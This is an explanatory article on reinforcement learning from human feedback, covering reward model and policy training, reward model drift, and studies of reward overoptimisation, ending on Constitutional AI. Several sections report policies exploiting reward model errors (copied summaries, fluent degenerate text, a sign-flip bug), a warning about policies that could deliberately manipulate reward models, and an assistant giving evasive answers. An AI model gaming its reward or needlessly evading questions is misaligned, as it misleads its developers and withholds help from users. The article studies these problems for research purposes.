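# Language models as policies and as reward models in reinforcement learning

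## The two roles and how each is trained

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers pretrain it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, by adjusting its weights until it predicts each next token well. To generate text, a program gives the network an opening text, called the prompt, then repeatedly draws a token from the predicted probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. The added tokens make up the response.

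A pretrained model continues a prompt, which is often not what a user wants. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, named George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a defeated senator and fragments of a list of dates. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

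Some of that further training is supervised, with the model learning to predict good answers that people have written. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. The agent's policy assigns probabilities to actions in each state, and training changes the policy to raise the expected reward. With language models, the network is the policy. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, each action is one more token, and the reward usually arrives once, when the response is complete. Since the text getting longer is the only change between tokens, many implementations treat the whole response as a single action. Lambert points out that one prompt and one response then make a complete episode, whereas a classical agent would go through many states.

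If the prompt is a maths problem with a known answer, a short program can check the response and supply the reward, which researchers call a verifiable reward. No such program exists for a prompt that asks for advice the night before a presentation, so developers train a second network to predict which responses people would prefer. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it uses language models in two roles. The policy writes responses, and training updates its weights to raise their reward. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score used to train a policy.

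The policy and the reward model usually both start as fine-tuned language models, but are then trained differently. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, set out what became the standard recipe. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on human-written demonstrations. It then used the fine-tuned model as the starting policy, and made a reward model by removing the final layer of a fine-tuned model and training the result to output one number. The reward models all had 6 billion parameters, partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

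| | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A prompt and a finished response | A prompt |
| Output | One number | A response, token by token |
| Source of data | Pairs of responses that people have compared | Its own responses, sampled afresh throughout training |
| Loss | High when the rejected response scores close to the chosen one or above it | Falls as the expected score rises; includes a cost for moving away from the starting model |
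| Success | Ranking new pairs as people would | Writing responses that people prefer, for which the score is a stand-in |

### The reward model

The reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The usual design, which Lambert describes, is a scalar reward model. The network reads the prompt $x$ and the response $y$ together, and a small linear layer turns its internal state at the last token into a score $r(x, y)$.

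To get from scores to choices, nearly everyone uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It sets the probability that a judge prefers one response to another at $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the label:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

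The loss is 0.693 when the two responses score equally, 0.05 when the chosen response is three points ahead, and 1.31 when it is one point behind. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a cooking question and subtracting 7 from every response to a tax question would not change the fit to the data. Training therefore determines the scores only up to a constant for each prompt, and a response that scores 2 on one prompt need not be better than a response that scores 1 on another. OpenAI shifted its scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero, but it applied the same shift to every prompt, which does not make scores comparable between prompts. For this reason, *From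 Approximation to Emergence* recommends evaluating a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects, and never treating the raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

A reward model can rank preference pairs poorly without causing any visible failure in policy training, because the policy algorithm only needs numerical scores and runs just as smoothly on inaccurate ones. *OR Else* (2026) trained a small scoring layer on top of a frozen 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using 8,000 preference pairs. The layer ranked 60–61% of its own training pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The paper then froze the layer and used it in every policy run.

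### The policy

Policy training needs prompts but no labels; InstructGPT used about 31,000. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights, and the adjusted policy writes the next batch. Responses sampled from the policy as it currently is are on-policy data. The aim of the whole loop is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

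The first term is the average score of the policy's responses, and the second is the KL penalty. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting policy, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of $\ln[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ over the policy's responses. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) used $\beta = 0.05$ by default. With that value, a response that the policy makes a thousand times more likely than the reference model does is penalized by about 0.35 points, which a moderately higher score easily offsets.

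Calculus supplies the update, the policy gradient. In words: make each sampled response likelier if it did better than expected and less likely if it did worse, in proportion to the margin. As a formula,

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[A(x,y)\,\sum_t \nabla \ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $\nabla \ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the direction in weight space that makes token $y_t$ likelier after the tokens before it, and $A$, the advantage, is how much better the response did than expected. The sum appears because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The derivation, which Lambert gives in full, rests on one identity, $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \ln \pi$. It turns the gradient of an average into an average of gradients, and sampling can estimate an average. The score enters only as a multiplier. No gradient passes through the reward model,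 so a program or a person could supply the number equally well.

Why the advantage and not the raw score? Subtracting any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves the expected gradient unchanged and can make the estimate much less noisy. It also disposes of the reward model's unknown constant for each prompt, which drops out in the subtraction. InstructGPT's algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), estimates what to subtract with a further network, the value model, which is often about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, removed that network. Its method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores them all and computes

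$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Every token of response $i$ then gets the same advantage $A_i$. DeepSeek sampled 64 responses per question. Its researchers remarked that comparing responses within a group suits reward models, which are themselves trained on comparisons between responses to the same question. Like PPO, GRPO clips the update, so once a token's probability has moved a set distance in the favoured direction, moving it further on the same batch no longer improves the objective.

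Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions with lopsided results. If answers are scored simply as right or wrong, a group of eight with four right answers has advantages of 1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one. With only one right answer, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. Lambert describes a dispute over whether to keep the division. Some researchers drop it because of this effect, but the questions it favours may be the hard ones, where the model can learn most from a rare success. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every deviation is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) filters out such groups during training.

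### One wrong score in each role

Suppose the policy writes four responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1, correctly ranking them by quality. Subtracting the mean of 0.5 and dividing by the standard deviation of 1.12 gives advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training therefore pushes hardest to make the best response more likely and the worst less likely.

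If the reward model mistakenly gives the worst response a 3, the mean rises to 1.5 and the advantages become 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 and, for the worst response, 1.34, so the worst response is reinforced most. The mistake also distorts the other three advantages. The second-best response, for example, should have been reinforced slightly but is now discouraged. In the next batch, the policy writes more responses like the worst one. If the mistake comes from a general feature, such as a confident tone, those responses also score 3 and the policy keeps moving in the same direction. Once all four responses in a group have the flaw and score 3, every advantage is zero, and nothing in that group would move the policy back.

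In reward model training, the same mistake is one misranked pair. The best response scores 2 and the worst scores 3, so the loss is 1.31 instead of the 0.05 that correct scores would have given. That loss is one term in an average over many pairs, and it is included only if someone collected and labeled that pair. Otherwise, the mistake affects neither the training loss nor the held-out accuracy.

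An error in the other direction is harder to notice. If the reward model had given the best response −2, the policy would have written fewer responses like it, so the error would gradually have shown up less often. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of the method's weaknesses, describes this problem in systems that keep collecting human feedback on the policy's latest responses. Features with overestimated rewards become more common in the data and those with underestimated rewards disappear, until the policy no longer writes the alternatives that could correct the reward model.

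### Fixed data and self-made data

The reward model learns by supervised learning on a fixed dataset, and an error matters in proportion to how often that kind of response appears in the dataset. A policy generates its own training data, and each update shifts the next batch towards whatever scored well in the last one. This amounts to a search for high scores, which also finds responses that the reward model scores too highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that a reward model tends to be inaccurate outside its training data, which is "precisely where the policy will learn to go".

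Under this objective, small scoring errors can have large effects. If training ran all the way to the optimum, a gap of $\Delta$ between the scores of two responses would multiply the odds between them by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.05$, a scoring error of a tenth of a point would multiply the odds by about 7, and an error of one point by nearly half a billion. Real runs stop far short of the optimum. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes more generally that policy optimisation can magnify errors that look minor in reward learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) used the same relation in reverse to derive a reward from the policy.

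Collecting more labels on the starting policy's responses does not fix this. Ackermann and colleagues showed that the reward model that best fits people's choices among those responses is generally not the one that best fits their choices among the current policy's responses. The two would be the same if the network could reproduce human judgement exactly, but it can only approximate it, and the best approximation depends on which responses are used to measure the fit. Even with unlimited data from the starting policy, the reward model converges on the wrong approximation for the current policy.

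Their remedy reuses the old preference pairs and gives more weight to those the current policy is more likely to write. They also reset the reference model to the current policy at each stage. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the share of summaries that beat the reference summary rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6% with their method. On a chatbot task, the gains were only about three or four points. They used a larger reward model instead of human judges throughout.

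It is less clear how much the reweighting helped. In a comparison with one run per method, PPO reached 59.6% and the full method 71.7%, but resetting the reference model alone reached 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain. To reduce noise, the researchers also raised each probability ratio to the power 0.001, which flattened the weights so much that a pair that had become $e^{100}$ times likelier would count only about 1.1 times as much. The argument about drift still holds, but the experiment supports resetting the reference model more strongly than reweighting the data.

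The more direct approach is to collect new data. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO that keeps training the reward model on the policy's latest samples, mixed with 10% of older data, because the old reward model may no longer be good enough for the current policy.

Drift does not always lead to exploitation. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used an answer key to check the reward on all 25,600 responses that the policy wrote in a run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 steps. A hundred steps with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy is a mild test, but few studies can make this check, since people generally train a reward model because they lack an answer key. When there is no answer key, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends testing the policy with an independent measure and looking closely at responses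 with unusually high scores.

### What goes wrong in each role

| Role | Problem | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Label noise | People disagree about which response is better |
| Reward model | Coverage | The preference pairs contain few or no examples of some kinds of response |
| Reward model | Drift | The policy's responses move away from those in the pairs |
| Policy | Exploration | Training can reinforce only what the policy happens to sample |
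| Policy | Credit assignment | One score has to serve for every token of a response |
| Policy | Loss of diversity | Updates concentrate probability on a few kinds of response |
| Policy | Exploiting errors | Responses that score too high become more common |

Labels are noisy even when labellers are careful. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI project, the researchers agreed with one another on the best of four texts in about 60% of cases, against 25% by chance. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness and some from real differences in taste, which a single score cannot represent. Lambert adds in a lecture that preferences also drift during labelling and depend on how the question is framed.

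Comparisons also lose information about how much better one response is than another. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example in which an evaluator always values one type of response at 1. The evaluator recognises a second type's value of 10 only 40% of the time, and otherwise values it at 0. The second type's average value to the evaluator is 4, but it loses 60% of comparisons, so a reward model that fits those labels perfectly will rank it lower.

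For the policy, credit assignment means working out which tokens contributed to the score. If a response makes a mistake, then corrects it and reaches the right answer, GRPO reinforces the mistake as strongly as the correction. A value model can in principle distinguish them by estimating the expected reward at each token, but *DeepSeekMath* notes that it is hard to train one accurately when only the last token receives a score. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) gives the value model several other attempts at the same problem, with their rewards, to compare each step against. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), credit assignment gets harder as tasks become more complex, so it is hardest for agents that take many steps before anyone knows whether they succeeded.

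A policy needs diverse responses to explore, because one that always writes the same thing discovers nothing new. The usual measure of diversity is entropy, $-\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \pi(y \mid x)$, which is high when probability is spread over many responses and near zero when one dominates. *What Broke & Why* (2026) documents a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, by which time it had stopped exploring. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) found that many policy gradient algorithms naturally lower entropy. Maximizing expected reward does not prevent this, because the expected reward is the same whether a policy spreads itself over ten equally good answers or repeats one of them. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies that narrow this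 way even when other outcomes offer nearly equal rewards. Some narrowing is welcome in an assistant, but it is harmful in a long training run because gains in accuracy stop once the policy can no longer explore, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports.

The KL penalty eases some of these problems and worsens others. It keeps the policy near responses that the reward model scores accurately, but it also makes unfamiliar responses harder to reach. *Reasoning Curriculum* omits the penalty to encourage exploration, and Lambert observes that many training runs for reasoning now do the same. These runs can do without it because their reward comes from checking against a known answer, and that check stays accurate as the policy changes. Omitting the penalty is much riskier with a learned reward model. In early RLHF experiments without it, language models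 often ended up writing nonsense that scored well.

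## 2017–2023: separate networks and a fixed reward model

The standard recipe trains a reward model once and then freezes it, but the system it descends from kept updating its reward model while the policy trained. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the game score or any other programmed reward. Contractors compared pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one with the better behaviour. The reward model learned to predict their choices, and the policy learned to earn the rewards it predicted. As the policy produced new clips, people compared some of them, and the reward model was updated on their choices. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for most of the tasks. A simulated robot learned to do a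 backflip, a task for which it is hard to write a reward by hand, from about an hour of feedback.

Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. Over the next six years, language model researchers mostly used a fixed reward model instead, because collecting comparisons during training was awkward, and they found that policies learned to exploit the fixed model's weaknesses.

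### Fresh labels or old ones

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* extended the method to text in 2019. The policy and the reward model were separate networks that both started from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In two of the four tasks, the policy was given an excerpt from a book and wrote the next 24 tokens. Labellers chose the happiest of four continuations in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. In the remaining two tasks, the policy summarised Reddit posts or news articles in up to 75 tokens, and labellers chose the best of four summaries.

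The researchers collected labels in two ways. In offline runs, they collected labels only on the starting model's responses, then trained the reward model and froze it. In online runs, they kept sending samples from the current policy to labellers and retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting from the pretrained network and using all the labels collected so far. They scheduled three quarters of the additional labels for the first half of each run.

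For the style tasks, fresh labels made no difference. With 5,000 labels each, online policies won 50% of comparisons against offline ones for happiness and 52% for description. For summaries, with 60,000 labels, the online policy won 64% of comparisons on Reddit posts (71% according to the paper's introduction) and 65% on news articles. The runs were noisy, though. On Reddit posts, the online policy with 60,000 labels won only 40% of comparisons against one with 30,000, and extra labels should not make a policy worse. The advantage of fresh labels may be real, but its size is unclear.

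Fresh labels also did not stop the summarising policies from copying. They lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers still preferred their summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. A sentence copied from the source is usually true to it, and the researchers found 26 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate, against 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries. But nobody had told the labellers to penalise copying, and looking for copied sentences is a quick way to check accuracy. The reward model had learned what the labellers rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers wanted, so retraining it on more of the same labels could not have helped.

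Online collection was also hard to manage. A bug in labelling, reward model training or policy training broke all three, and careless labellers were detected only after some of their bad labels had been used to train the reward model. Another bug flipped the sign of the reward. Because the instructions told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the policy learned to write nothing else, whatever the prompt, though its text stayed fluent. The researchers were asleep at the time and later suggested that any labeller should be able to stop a run. For future projects, they recommended working in batches: train a reward model and freeze it, train a policy against it, collect labels on the new policy's responses, and repeat.

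### The attempt to share one network

The policy and the reward model start from the same weights and read the same text, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes an attempt to combine them into one network with two outputs, one for the next token and one for the score. One aim was for policy training to improve the scoring too. A frozen reward model does not improve as the policy does, whereas one that shares the policy's weights might stay strong enough that the policy could not exploit it. Sharing would also save computation, because a single pass through the network could produce both outputs.

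Several attempts to train one network in both roles failed, and the researchers blamed the imbalance in the data. They had at most 60,000 labelled samples for the reward model and 2 million episodes for the policy, or about 33 episodes per label. If the network trained on equal amounts of both, it would go through the labels about 33 times, and reward models overfit long before that. The separate reward models got a single pass, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* later reported that more than one pass quickly made a reward model worse on new pairs. If the shared network also went through the labels only once, nearly all its updates would come from policy training, with little to keep the scores accurate. The researchers hoped later work would overcome the shortage of labels. Since 2024, several systems have used one network trained in both roles.

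In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested a more limited kind of sharing, between the policy and the value model, which estimates during PPO how much reward to expect. The 2019 project had built the value model into the policy's network. The policy reached clearly higher reward when Stiennon and colleagues gave the value model its own network. They explain that with shared weights, the value model's early updates can partly destroy what the policy learned in pretraining. A separate value model can also start as a copy of the reward model, though it takes up more memory. This does not show that a policy and a reward model cannot share a network, since a value model only steadies policy training and supplies no reward.

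### Higher scores, worse summaries

Stiennon and colleagues returned to Reddit posts and followed the advice about batches. They selected about 123,000 posts whose authors had added a summary of 24 to 48 tokens, a narrow range meant to keep length from deciding the comparisons. They trained their labellers closely and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues used about 65,000 comparisons to train reward models and then policies with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters.

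People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. A model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, was preferred 43% of the time. The larger policy trained with the same method as the first was preferred about 65% of the time, even after a correction for its longer summaries.

To test the effect of stronger optimisation, the researchers then trained a series of policies against one reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and had people compare each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters. The summaries improved with light optimisation but then got worse, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually, its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. At a KL divergence of 250, compared with 14 and 18 for the main policies, the summaries were long,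 poor and peculiar, but still gave the rough gist of the post. Because this experiment used human judgements, it is the most direct evidence of overoptimisation from these years, although it used an earlier reward model, trained on about three quarters of the data.

To test the reward models, the researchers took good summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The smaller reward model scored the altered summary higher about two thirds of the time. Most of the training posts were about relationships, where such a question often belongs. The larger reward model made this mistake only a quarter of the time, but it scored a post's title, repeated twice, above the same title given once in about 42% of cases, compared with 15% for the smaller model.

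The reward model also became less reliable as the policy improved. The larger reward model agreed with labellers on 70% of pairs from the model trained only to imitate, but on 62% of pairs from the policy trained by reinforcement learning. Some of this drop may be drift, but the labellers' agreement with one another also fell, from 71% to 60%, so the newer pairs were harder to tell apart.

Stiennon and colleagues gave the policy, the reward model and the value model the same number of parameters. For InstructGPT, OpenAI instead trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model, so the largest policy was about 29 times the size of its reward model. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a 175-billion-parameter reward model could have fitted held-out comparisons better. But it was unstable,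 which made it a poor starting point for the value model, and PPO would have needed far more compute with two more networks of that size. In early experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models led to equally strong policies. Using the same one throughout also made policies of different sizes easier to compare. The choice assumed that a more accurate reward model need not produce a better policy, an assumption that researchers tested properly only in 2025 and 2026.

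### Measuring overoptimisation with a stand-in for people

Collecting enough human comparisons to track the rise and fall of quality at hundreds of points is too expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a four-step procedure in which a reward model replaced the human judges.

1. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They called it the gold reward model.
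2. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring one as better. This gave 100,000 preference pairs, of which they held back a tenth for testing.
3. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on these labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked its average score from both the proxy and the gold model.

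They optimised with PPO, usually without a KL penalty, and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which samples $n$ responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-$n$ changes no weights, but the selected responses follow a different distribution from the policy's ordinary ones. The standard formula for the KL divergence between the two distributions is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let $R$ be the gain in gold reward. The curves that fitted were

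$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The coefficient $a$ sets how fast the reward rises at first, and $b$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors later reduce it. The two methods have different coefficients. The researchers chose the formula for best-of-$n$ after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then found that it also fit results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails for very small $d$, because its slope approaches infinity as $d$ approaches zero.

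Take $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$, numbers chosen only to make the arithmetic easy:

| Samples per prompt | KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The gold reward peaks at $d = a/2b = 2$ and returns to its starting value at $d = a/b = 4$. Past the peak, each extra sample uses more computation and makes the chosen response worse on average, while the proxy's score keeps rising. The last row is an extrapolation, because 60,000 samples correspond to a $d$ of only about 3.2. With the same coefficients, the formula for reinforcement learning would peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, or about 20. PPO did move much further from the starting policy than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare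 how hard two different methods have optimised. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy's score, although PPO reached a somewhat higher peak.

One prompt from the experiments was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy rated "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it rated highest a response about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Individual prompts do not follow the curve neatly, however. Out of 30,000, the proxy's top-rated response was about a pothole, and it got the highest scores of all from both models.

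That last result also shows the weak point of the design. The gold model scored the pothole at 0.55, above the sponge, so the "truth" in these experiments includes the gold model's own mistakes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the proxies may resemble the gold model more than a reward model resembles people. Their setup also leaves out errors like those behind the copied summaries, where the labels themselves differ from what anyone wanted. The curves measure how far a proxy departs from its labeller, and the peak could come earlier if the labellers were people.

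### Why the true reward falls

It is easy to see why an imperfect proxy would slow progress. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, with both following a bell curve. Picking responses with high proxy scores then picks partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, in proportion to their variances:

$$\text{expected gain in gold score} = \text{gain in proxy score} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

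If the gold reward and the noise have equal variance, a response that scores two points above average is on average one point better in gold reward. But noise of this kind only shrinks the gain, so the gold reward would keep rising as the policy searched harder, but in the experiments it fell.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy learns to give longer answers higher scores and continues to do so long after the extra words stop helping. In their interpretation, ordinary noise lowers $a$, and failures on unfamiliar responses account for most of $b$.

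Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, and for reinforcement learning $a$ hardly changed with size, so extra parameters mainly delayed the fall in gold score. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many labels improved the gold score substantially, while training four times on the same labels did not improve it.

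Policy size mattered less than one might expect, at least in a comparison of only two sizes. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The more capable policy therefore did not exploit the proxy's errors sooner. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for policies capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model, which theirs were not.

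### Later tests of the curves

The same rise and fall has appeared in methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of gold scores. The reinforcement learning curve fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-$n$ curve, fitted about equally well. The rise and fall therefore seems solid, but its exact formula is less certain.

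What Gao and colleagues could not find was a clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence allowed, the greatest achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}$$

The reasoning starts with drawing many numbers from a bell curve and keeping the largest. The largest of $N$ draws lies about $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ standard deviations above the mean, so each further improvement takes many times more draws. A policy choosing among responses faces two such limits, and the lower one determines the gain. With an allowance of $K$, the policy can be about as selective as choosing the best of $e^K$ responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, so they cannot identify the best of more than $2M$.

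To test the rule, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\ln M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, while $M$ itself explained only 57.1%. The trend held with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking. Plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the data for that proxy don't show whether the square root is needed. For the larger proxies with clean labels, the tests favoured the square root.

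Under this rule, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. The rule also implies that with ten times as many comparisons, a policy can safely move about 2.3 units of KL divergence further. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human labels or policy training. It assumes that all comparisons come from pairs chosen in advance, so it does not apply when a reward model is updated with new labels on the policy's latest responses.

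### What the remedies achieved

**KL penalties.** In some runs, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* adjusted the strength of the KL penalty automatically to hold the divergence at a chosen value. Without the penalty, in a test with an artificial reward for positive sentiment, the policy produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The penalty certainly prevents this kind of degenerate text, but it is doubtful that it does more than stopping early would. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, policies at the same KL divergence had about the same gold reward with or without a penalty. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence. It even allowed a higher proxy score at a given divergence, with no matching gain in gold reward. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

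An **ensemble** is a set of reward models trained separately for the same task. Christiano and colleagues trained each member on a different random sample of the comparisons and averaged their scores, so that one member's errors counted for less. They also showed people the clips on which the members' scores differed most, but in some tasks this made the results worse. A more cautious design lowers the reward wherever the scores differ, which discourages the policy from producing behaviour that the members score differently. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or similarly pessimistic scoring reduced overoptimisation. One of these, by Eisenstein and colleagues, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

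Reward models trained on the same labels can make the same mistakes, so combining them in an ensemble cannot eliminate the problem. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on summaries that people had edited to be both better and shorter. Other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the smaller reward model preferred it only 64% of the time and the larger one 66%. Averaging the two models would barely reduce this bias towards length, and because they agree, comparing their scores would not reveal it.

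**Retraining the reward model on the policy's outputs** targets errors that the policy has found. Stiennon and colleagues trained four generations of reward models on a growing set of comparisons between summaries. Of the roughly 17,600 comparisons they added for the last generation, about 12,000 included at least one summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning against the previous reward model. They also improved the training settings and cleaned the data at the same time, so it is impossible to tell how much of the progress came from the new labels.

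The curve for reinforcement learning gives a prediction. Split a journey of length $d$ into $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model at the start of each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances simply add up, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b \ln \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b \ln d) + b\,d \ln k$$

The last term is the benefit of retraining. With $a = 1$, $b = 0.25$ and $d = 10$, using one reward model throughout gives a gain of 4.2, and using four in succession gives 7.7. The benefit grows with the logarithm of $k$, so the first few retrainings matter most. It affects only the $b$ part of the curve, so fresh labels help with unfamiliar responses but not with ordinary noise. Gao and colleagues derived this result without testing it, and they expected it to fail if the stages became very short.

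The theoretical case for retraining the reward model is strong, and a later result on drift by Ackermann and colleagues adds to it. The direct evidence from this period is weaker, and much of it comes from the noisy summarisation runs of 2019. Retraining also can't correct an error until a policy has found it and learned to exploit it. REFORM, a method presented at the ACL conference in 2026, looks for errors earlier by using the reward model itself to search for responses that it scores wrongly.

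## 2022–2024: language models asked to judge, and compared as actors

Retraining a reward model requires new labels, which people supplied in the systems described so far. The AI company Anthropic used a language model to produce some of these labels. Its earlier assistant, trained on human labels, often gave evasive answers to sensitive questions because labellers had rewarded evasiveness. Correcting this with human labels would have required writing new instructions and collecting the data again, whereas with a language model as the labeller, most of the work is changing the instructions.

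### From human labels to a model's labels

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a method with two stages. In the first, supervised stage, an assistant trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. It then criticises its answer using a written principle and rewrites it. It does this four times per prompt, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. A pretrained model learns to imitate the rewritten answers and becomes the starting policy for the second stage.

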